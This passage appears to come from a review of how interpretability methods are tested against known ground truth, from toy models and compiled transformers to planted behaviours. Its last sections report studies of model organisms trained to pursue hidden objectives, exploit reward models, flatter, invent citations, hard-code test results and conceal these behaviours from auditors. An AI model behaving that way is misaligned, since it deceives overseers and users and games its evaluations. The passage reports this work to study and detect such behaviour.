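Prieto and colleagues attribute both patterns to helpful interference. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so it helps if the presence of one raises the network's output for the other. In an extreme case, the network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, it partly inferred "Beatles" from the surrounding words, such as the band members' surnames, which improved the reconstruction 81% of the time.

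Arranging features in clusters also takes smaller weights. A network that keeps every feature separate must give each one a direction of length about one, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the network stores only the m main patterns of co-occurrence, its squared weights add up to just m. A penalty on large weights therefore favours clusters.

The circle of months shows that ordinary features can be arranged in a circle, so a circle need not be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Each month has its own direction in this network by construction, and a linear readout restored the months almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). A similar circle of weekdays in language models looked like a counterexample to the hypothesis.

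But circles and maps can also appear without any correlation in the data. In another experiment by Prieto and colleagues, a network learned to tell which direction one US city lies from another, such as north-west. A probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, again with an R² of 0.98. The network also used these coordinates, since its accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the experimenters removed everything except the directions encoding them, but to 22% when they removed only those directions. The map appeared because the network computed with coordinates, and the way cities were paired in the data would not have produced it.

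The toy model is also used to test other methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to check a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The method should find one mechanism per feature, consisting of that feature's column of W. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the connections between features. Where feature directions overlap, two features can seem connected even though the connection serves no purpose. They regard these interference weights as a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits across inputs rather than for one input at a time.

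### Data from percolation

The toy network receives its planted features directly as inputs, whereas a network given pixels or text has to infer the relevant hidden variables. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) designed data for this harder case in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*.

They began with the question of what makes real data learnable at all. Approximating an arbitrary continuous function of d inputs to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ samples. With 100 inputs and an error of 0.1, that is 10¹⁰⁰. Real data must therefore have a great deal of structure, and they wanted four properties in particular:

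- **Sparsity.** Any given concept is relevant to few inputs. Sparse autoencoders depend on this.
- **Hierarchy.** Categories contain subcategories, which is one cause of absorption in sparse autoencoders.
- **Power laws.** A few categories are very common and a great many are rare. This could help to explain why the errors of large models fall so regularly as the amount of data grows.
- **Low dimension.** Valid inputs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, so far fewer samples are enough.

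SynthSAEBench has separate settings for its hierarchy, firing rates and correlations. In the percolation data, all four properties come from one random process.

Percolation theory studies randomly filled grids. Suppose each site of a d-dimensional grid is occupied with probability p, and neighbouring occupied sites form clusters. In many dimensions, a cluster almost never closes a loop, so it can be treated as a tree. Each site has 2d neighbours, so a path outwards through the cluster meets 2d − 1 new neighbours at each site, of which p(2d − 1) are occupied on average. A cluster can grow forever only if this number is above one, so the critical value is p = 1/(2d − 1), or 1/199 in 100 dimensions.

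Exactly at this value, clusters of all sizes occur. The number of large clusters with s sites is proportional to s^(−5/2), so clusters ten times as large are about 316 times rarer. The clusters are fractals of dimension 4, however many dimensions the grid has. These numbers follow from the theory, so the designer doesn't have to choose them.

The occupied sites are the data points. Adding the links within a cluster one at a time in random order gives a hierarchy. Each link joins two smaller clusters, and the generator creates a new hidden variable that all points in the merged cluster share. Early links produce variables for small subcategories, and the last one produces a variable for the whole cluster.

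### The algorithm on five points

Nobody can simulate a grid with 100 dimensions, because even two sites along each side would make 2¹⁰⁰ sites. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson instead generate the trees directly with an algorithm they call the cyclic coalescent. It places all points in a random circular order, each as a group of its own, and then repeats three operations until one group is left:

1. Draw one of all the points at random and find its group.
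2. Draw a random point from the next group in the circle and link the two points.
3. Merge the two groups and create a hidden variable for the result.

Take five points in the circular order A, D, B, E, C, with A following C again. One possible run is:

| Step | First point | Its group | Next group | Second point | New link | New hidden variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D | B | B | D–B | z₁, shared by B and D |
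| 2 | C | C | A | A | C–A | z₂, shared by A and C |
| 3 | B | B, D | E | E | B–E | z₃, shared by B, D and E |
| 4 | A | A, C | B, D, E | B | A–B | z₄, shared by all five |

The result is a tree in which B is linked to D, E and A, and A is also linked to C. The algorithm is equally likely to produce any of the 125 possible trees on five labelled points.

It works because a random point is more likely to come from a large group. With k groups left among n points, two groups of sizes nᵢ and nⱼ merge next with probability

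(nᵢ + nⱼ) / (n(k − 1)).

Before step 3, the groups have two, two and one members, so the two pairs merge with probability 4/10, and each pair merges with E with probability 3/10. An earlier theorem shows that merging with these probabilities is equivalent to adding the links of a random tree in random order, which is the process described above. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points, so large datasets are practical.

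The generator first sets the cluster sizes by adding points one by one. Each point starts a new cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one, with larger clusters more likely to be chosen. This gives the exponent of 5/2. The generator then assigns coordinates by placing each point a random step away from the one it is linked to. The network receives only the coordinates.

### Targets

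The network has to predict one number for each point. Each hidden variable's value is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each point also has a variable of its own. The target is the sum of the variables that apply to the point, divided by the square root of their number so that every target has the same variance.

Suppose the values are z₁ = −0.4, z₂ = −1.1, z₃ = 1.0 and z₄ = 0.5.

| Point | Shared variables | Own variable | Sum | Target |
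|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z₄, z₂ | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.17 |
| B | z₄, z₃, z₁ | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| C | z₄, z₂ | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.69 |
| D | z₄, z₃, z₁ | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| E | z₄, z₃ | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

B, D and E share z₃ and have similar targets, while A and C share the negative z₂. In a real dataset the hierarchy is much deeper. The expected number of merges for a point in a cluster of s points is √(πs/2), which is about 560 for a cluster of 200,000.

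### What the trained networks contained

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without attention, on two datasets. One was a single cluster of 200,000 points. The other came from two million points in clusters of many sizes, without those that had fewer than 500 points. They compared the networks with ridge regression, which is linear, and with a rule that copies the target of the nearest other point. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the targets that each explains:

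| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest point | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| MLP | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The task is clearly not linear, and the networks learned it about as well as seems practically possible. But copying the nearest point works almost as well and requires no knowledge of the hierarchy. The high R² therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned categories or only interpolates between nearby points.

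Linear probes provide more specific evidence. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson trained them to read the hidden variables at various depths of the hierarchy from the raw coordinates and from each layer's activations. The probes were consistently more accurate on the activations than on the coordinates. The difference was smaller for variables that cover a large part of a cluster, perhaps because the positions of the points already reveal the coarse categories.

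Probes did about equally well on all three blocks of layers, both for single variables and for partial sums down the hierarchy. There was therefore no sign that the network builds up the sum step by step, with broad categories in the first layer and finer ones later. The network may not organise the hidden variables the way the generator does.

Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson call the probing experiments a proof of concept because they are correlational and include no interventions. The comparison with raw coordinates is also limited by a difference in size. The input has only 100 coordinates, while the layers have between 256 and 2,048 activations, and a larger nonlinear expansion of the input can make variables easier to read even if its weights are random. Probes on an untrained network of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from learning.

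### Grammars and board games

The percolation hierarchy consists of categories and subcategories. Language also has a hierarchy of wholes and parts, in which sentences contain phrases and phrases contain words. A formal grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules, can generate data with this structure. For example, a rule might replace a symbol with a pair of brackets around another symbol. The designer knows how the rules produced each string. For a string of brackets, the hidden variables include how deeply each position is nested.

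In 2025 Menon and colleagues trained transformers on such languages and then trained sparse autoencoders on the transformers' activations. Some latents matched known variables, such as parts of speech or nesting depth, but the results depended heavily on how they trained the autoencoders. Changing a latent that matched a variable also did not always change the transformer's output as expected, though a score based only on correlation would have been high even for those latents.

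Board games provide known hidden variables in a more natural setting. A model trained only on lists of moves is never shown the board, but the moves determine where every piece stands. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used models trained on chess and Othello to score sparse autoencoders by how well single latents detected facts about the board, such as a knight on a certain square, and by how much of the position the latents could reconstruct together. Linear probes trained with the true positions did better than the autoencoders, so the activations contained more information about the board than the latents captured.

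Othello also shows that ground-truth labels can describe the data in different terms from the ones a model uses. Li and colleagues, who first looked for the board in such a model in 2022, labelled each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly with these labels and nonlinear ones did well, which suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. The two sets of labels contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but converting one into the other is not a linear operation, so linear probes worked well only with the labels that matched the model's representation.

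### Beliefs about a hidden state

Sometimes a network cannot represent the generator's hidden variable because it cannot be determined from the data. For example, a hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. Suppose it has two states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. It emits the letter A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2.

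An observer who starts with no idea of the state gives state 1 a probability of 0.5. After one A, the probability that the process was in state 1 is

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73.

After the first A, allowing for a possible switch, the probability that the process is now in state 1 is 0.68. After a second A, it is 0.78. The best possible prediction of the next letter depends on this probability, the observer's belief, because the actual state is unknown. A probe for the actual state would be wrong about a third of the time after the first A, even in a network that predicted as well as possible.

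With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points for all the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol of such a process and recovered the fractal with a linear regression on the activations. For another process, they could recover the beliefs only by combining activations from several layers. Piotrowski and colleagues found in 2025 that a transformer's layers compute these beliefs with a restricted form of the calculation above, because attention processes earlier symbols in parallel rather than one after another.

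The right answer key in these experiments is what an ideal observer could know at each point, not the list of hidden states that actually occurred. The designer has to calculate this key from the generator.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Even when we fully know a rule, we may not know how a network carries it out. Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a number p, like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 59. The networks placed the numbers on circles, as earlier research had found, and the paper describes two ways of using a circle to add.

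The **clock** algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points.

The **pizza** algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the correct angle. In general, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the answer, so pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line. The network only has to find which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. Averaging is linear, and the remaining step needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute.

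The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c. With w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k sets the spacing on the circle, the scores are:

- **clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the score is weak when a and b are almost opposite. On a clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. Networks use several circles with different values of k, which helps because two numbers opposite on one circle may be close together on another. In a pizza-type network, one circle gave the correct answer for 32.8% of all sums and three circles for 91.4%.

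Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one that always gave both numbers equal attention. In the equal-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula about 75%. The strength of that network's correct answers depended on the distance between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts, but distance hardly mattered in the network with ordinary attention. They concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn different algorithms for the same task.

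Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They analysed groups of neurons together instead of one at a time, starting with the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the same flat disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc, so by this measure the clock network was also a pizza network.

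They also offered a reason. A typical neuron in this layer receives

cos(2πfa/59 + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/59 + φ₂),

where f is the neuron's frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron of a group, the group's inputs form a disc. If they are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the clock. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly always almost equal with both kinds of attention. A torus appeared when the network received the two numbers side by side without first adding their vectors.

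*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes what both kinds of network have in common at a higher level. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers at roughly regular intervals, about four apart in one example. Several groups with different intervals together single out one number, much as the remainders from several divisions identify a number in the Chinese remainder theorem.

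The disagreement arises partly because Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the outputs and their gradients, while the reply relied mainly on one layer inside the network. Two networks can share a representation in that layer and still differ in how strongly their outputs depend on the distance between a and b. The reply does weaken the claim that ordinary attention leads to the clock algorithm, which needs a representation that almost never appeared. The dispute is also a problem for anyone who wants to use modular addition as a test with a known answer, because researchers still disagree about the answer after years of work on networks with a single layer of attention.

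### Is there only one correct explanation?

Even if different networks learn different algorithms, each network might still have a single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

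Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. Many different circuits reproduced XOR perfectly, and a single circuit often allowed several interpretations. The other strategy is to start with a possible algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps, even when the researcher replaces their values with values from other inputs. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places.

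An even smaller network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. It has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and it answers 1 if the output is above 0.5.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings of the network fit every row of the table. If any value of h₁ above zero counts as "true", the first neuron computes "at least one input is 1", the second computes "both are 1", and the network outputs "at least one, but not both". If only the value 1 counts as "true", the first neuron already computes XOR, and the second seems to add nothing.

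An intervention can distinguish the two readings here. If we set h₁ to 2, its value for the inputs 1 and 1, and h₂ to 0, its value for the inputs 0 and 0, the output is 2 and the network answers 1. The first reading predicts this answer, while the second predicts 0. Interventions can therefore rule out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues show that several can remain even after every possible intervention of this kind has been tried.

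When several explanations fit the same network, researchers can accept all of them as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. They can also adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. If the network contains two copies of the same mechanism, finding a circuit for each is a correct result. Two incompatible accounts of what the same neurons do are a more serious problem, because at most one can describe the steps the network actually takes.

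The networks in these tests were built to be tiny, so it was unclear how well the result would apply to larger ones. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied groups of 12 neurons in pretrained language models, which were small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each group. The questions took two steps to answer. For example, the model had to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* to reach the answer, Scar. Yavuz then overwrote the 12 neurons with the values they had when the model was asked only who the main character is.

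In 28 of 32 such cases, across three models, this was enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect. The whole group was rarely necessary, and in 8 of the 28 cases a single neuron was enough. In 17 cases, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change the answer alone. Someone who found only one of these subsets could easily have presented it as the mechanism.

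These separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower. They existed in 13 of 15 cases below a certain confidence level and in 4 of 13 above it, although Yavuz chose that level after seeing some of the results. A small effect is enough to change a low-confidence answer, and many neurons can produce one, so some of these subsets may not be complete mechanisms.

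Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how neurons can pass the usual checks without containing the relevant information. In questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because their values were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, but there was no evidence that they held information about the particular city.

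## Can a known mechanism be planted in the network itself?

Training may not produce the mechanism a designer had in mind, so the designer can choose the mechanism first and put it into the network. The hand-set network that counts coloured pixels was one example. For transformers, a compiler can translate a short program into weights, much as an ordinary compiler translates source code into machine instructions.

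### From a program to an attention head

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler for RASP, a small programming language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. A transformer keeps one vector for each token (a word or character) of its input. Every layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them, so they act as a shared memory called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, while MLP layers work on each position separately.

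RASP has operations that match these parts. The main example in the paper is a program that calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` writes 1 wherever the token is an x and 0 elsewhere. It looks at one position at a time, so the compiler turns it into an MLP layer.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. This becomes the pattern of an attention head, which determines where the head looks.
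3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages `is_x` over the selected positions. This becomes the output of the same head.

For the input x, a, c, x, the compiled network calculates the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to each selected position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

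An attention head gives each position a score and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of that score. The compiler sets the score to 100 for selected positions and 0 for the others, so the selected positions share nearly all the weight equally. If a program selects nothing, the head must still distribute its weight. Every input therefore begins with a special start token, which can have a score of 50. This token gets almost no weight when another position is selected and almost all the weight when none is.

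Because a head can only average, counting takes an extra step. To count w selected tokens, the compiled head attends equally to them and the start token, so the start token gets a weight of 1/(1 + w). An MLP layer converts this weight, v, into a count by calculating 1/v − 1. With three selected tokens, the start token gets 1/4 and the MLP returns 3. The paper's sorting program uses this count to find each number's place in the sorted list.

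The compiler gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and orders the operations so that the layers can carry them out in sequence. Attention and MLP layers must alternate, so the network for the x program has two of each, and the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. The ground truth is therefore known exactly, because the first MLP and one head in the second attention layer perform the whole computation.

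### Why compiled weights look unlike trained ones

The network for the x program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. Each variable can be read from its own coordinates in the activations, whereas trained networks often spread features over many neurons. The network has no superposition, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero.

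Compiled networks also perform unusual computations. A language model predicts probabilities for the next token, and its components often raise some of these slightly and lower others. RASP can't express this kind of calculation. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a method. They add that some methods might depend on properties that only trained networks have, so failing such a test doesn't always rule a method out.

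They also tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix to do this, kept all other weights fixed, and penalised differences from the compiled network's output, both at each layer and at the end. The x program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept dimensions of their own, the letters that don't matter disappeared, and the position markers shared dimensions in superposition.

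But compression can change the mechanism. A compressed version of the sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The compiled network stores each number's target place as a category, with one dimension per place, whereas the compressed network seems to store it as a single quantity. The ground truth from the compiler therefore no longer describes the compressed network exactly.

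### Training towards a known circuit

InterpBench uses a compiled program as the ground truth, but the network's weights are learned in training. Gupta and colleagues assign each part of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of a new transformer, then train the transformer with interchange interventions. In each intervention, they run the transformer on a base input but replace one component's output with its output on another input, the source.

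Suppose the base input is x, a, c, x and the source is c, x, x, a. On the source, `is_x` is 0, 1, 1, 0. If the program runs on the base but takes `is_x` from the source, its answer changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The transformer has to give the same changed answer when the trainer replaces the output of the MLP assigned to `is_x` with that MLP's output on the source. If it does so for every pair of inputs, that MLP carries the variable.

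Let H be the program, T the transformer, b the base, s the source and y the correct answer for b. H[V ← s](b) is the program's answer on b when variable V takes its value from s, and π(V) is the component assigned to V. With ℓ as the measure of error, the loss has three terms:

- **Matching:** ℓ(H[V ← s](b), T[π(V) ← s](b)). Swapping a variable in the program and swapping its component in the transformer must have the same effect.
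- **Strictness:** ℓ(y, T[U ← s](b)), where U is a component without an assigned variable. Swapping it must leave the answer correct.
- **Behaviour:** ℓ(y, T(b)). The transformer must answer correctly when nobody intervenes.

The matching and behaviour terms come from an earlier method, and Gupta and colleagues added the strictness term. Without it, one spare component could add a quantity to the output while another subtracted it. The answers would be right and the assigned components would pass every test, but swapping either spare component alone would still change the output. Networks trained without the strictness term did have components outside the circuit that influenced their answers.

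Of the collection's 86 transformers, 85 follow compiled programs for tasks such as reversing a sequence or checking whether numbers are prime. The other follows a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers described in GPT-2 for choosing the right person's name. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the compiled programs for their main tests and trained these networks until they passed every matching and strictness check on the validation data.

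The circuits are less certain under other interventions. The strictness term lets a spare component contribute a constant, because swapping one input for another doesn't change a constant. Setting the component to zero removes that constant. In the network that compares opening and closing brackets, swapping spare components had no effect, but zeroing a typical one changed 75% of the answers.

Replacing all the spare components at once with their average outputs is also a harsher test. In the network for the x program, none of the resulting answers stayed within 0.05 of the original, and only 29% stayed within 0.1. Across the 14 classification tasks, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. Gupta and colleagues note that changing so many components together can produce activations the network never has in normal use. Geng and colleagues got their near-perfect agreement by using values from other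 inputs instead, which is closer to how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. Testers who treat an InterpBench circuit as the correct answer should therefore also use values from other inputs.

### Are the trained versions more realistic?

Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of one MLP matrix in networks for the x program. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from an ordinarily trained network's weight distribution was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the InterpBench network. A divergence of 0 would mean the distributions were identical.

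They also ran a circuit-discovery method on all three kinds of network, removed the components it rejected, and recorded the remaining accuracy at various thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for InterpBench networks and 0.57 with those for compiled ones.

InterpBench improves on compiled weights on both measures. Networks trained without the strictness term scored slightly better still, at 0.12 and 0.86, even though their circuits were wrong. Weights trained by gradient descent will probably have a similar distribution whatever they compute, so these scores are weak evidence that InterpBench networks are organised like ordinary ones. Each InterpBench network also performs only one small task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these networks because there were too few features to show superposition.

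### How circuit-discovery methods ranked

They compared five methods by how well each ranked the true connections above the others. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates these effects from gradients, and a variant averages gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. Two versions of subnetwork probing, one for components and one for connections, learn a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible.

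ACDC had the best results overall. The table shows the probability that a random ACDC score is higher than a random score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing by connection | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing by component | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
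| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

The top three methods are close, and ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing by connection is statistically significant but tiny. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing by component, whereas an earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits people had worked out by hand, found the two about equally good.

The way the networks were made may have influenced this ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfection. Small gradients would put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage, but not ACDC, which doesn't use gradients. EAP with integrated gradients did well anyway, so the problem doesn't affect every gradient method equally.

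### Benchmarks and compilers since 2025

Newer benchmarks differ in whether they favor a known answer or a realistic network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits and variables in language models, describes the tasks with known circuits as relatively simple because people have to design the circuits by hand. It scores circuits mainly by faithfulness, which doesn't require knowing the true circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports good results from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable. These are gains in faithfulness, and Geng and colleagues showed that a more faithful circuit is not always closer to the true one.

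*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses known circuits as training data for a model meant to find circuits in new networks. InterpBench had too few distinct cases for this, so the paper added more and divided them into 25 for development and 16 for the final test, keeping related cases in the same group. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses InterpBench for a different task, explaining what each component does once the circuit is known.

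Compiled networks also remain useful on their own, because a compiler can produce two mechanisms for the same task. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiled two programs that detect an a followed by a b. One applies a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is an a and the current one a b. Their outputs matched at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. Because their behaviour on these inputs is identical, a method that tells them apart on these inputs must be using the internals.

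Few programs are available so far. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86. *Weights to Code* (2026) works in the opposite direction, extracting a readable program from a trained network of a restricted design, the Discrete Transformer, so nobody has to write the program beforehand.

Other compilers write into existing language models. Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer (2026) puts a computer into the weights of a pretrained model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer to insert a whole language model into another. Lindner and colleagues had suggested compiling only part of a network. This could place a known mechanism among ordinary trained weights, though the compiled part might still stand out.

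### Planting a behaviour in a language model

Researchers can also fine-tune (further train) a large language model until it has a particular hidden behaviour. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. An auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is then tries to find it.

With this approach, the designer knows what the model does and which training texts produced that behaviour, but not which components are responsible. A test can therefore check whether the auditor names the right behaviour, but not whether the auditor's account of the internals is correct.

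Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model the objective of pleasing reward models, the automatic judges that score answers during training. They first trained it on generated documents about supposed errors in these judges, then trained it to exploit some of the errors and conceal its objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the objective. SAEs helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The fourth team had neither the data nor the model's weights.

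Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one in two ways:

- **Transcripts:** the model trained on 3,000 generated conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
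- **Documents:** the model trained on 40,000 generated documents describing fictional evaluations in which it had behaved this way.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to imitate good answers, while a method called KTO also trained them to avoid confessions. The combinations produced 56 models.

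The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many text openings for the target model to continue, and it needs no access to the target's internals.

Five other tools read or changed activations, including an SAE and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The table shows how the average success rate with these five tools differed from the rate with chat alone.

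| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | SFT | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

The tools helped most on the models that were already easiest to audit. SAEs brought little benefit overall but helped in some cases. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose latents pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two tools that used a helper model.

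An agent in AuditBench can fail even when its tool finds relevant evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, and the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of such problems. The agent saw these latents but asked only general coding questions. Success rates in AuditBench therefore measure the tool and the agent together, and a more capable agent might succeed more often with the same tool.

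### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Even a successful audit may say little about behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, including models with false beliefs, models trained on bad advice and models that guard a secret word. They ran each one and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

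δ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before).

δ often revealed the topics of the fine-tuning data even when the texts were unrelated to them, which suggests that fine-tuning changed more than how a model responds to those topics. When the researchers translated δ into tokens, 20 to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. They also added a multiple of δ to a model's activations while it wrote. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking then wrote about cake.

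An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. Without the results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. On the five false-belief organisms tested, the agent did about as well when δ was computed from the earlier pretrained model instead of the immediate predecessor, and so also included the effects of chat training.

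Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along δ with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

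This is a serious problem for tests that compare a model with its original, because a method can succeed by detecting the topic of the training texts without identifying how the model produces the behaviour. It may also partly explain why interpretability tools did better on document-trained models in AuditBench.

### What made the traces weaker

As a first remedy, Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Even one ordinary text for every ten about the planted facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, where 2 meant identifying only the subject. But some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the planted facts less well.

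A weaker behaviour is harder to detect, so a fair comparison has to keep its strength constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data then had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

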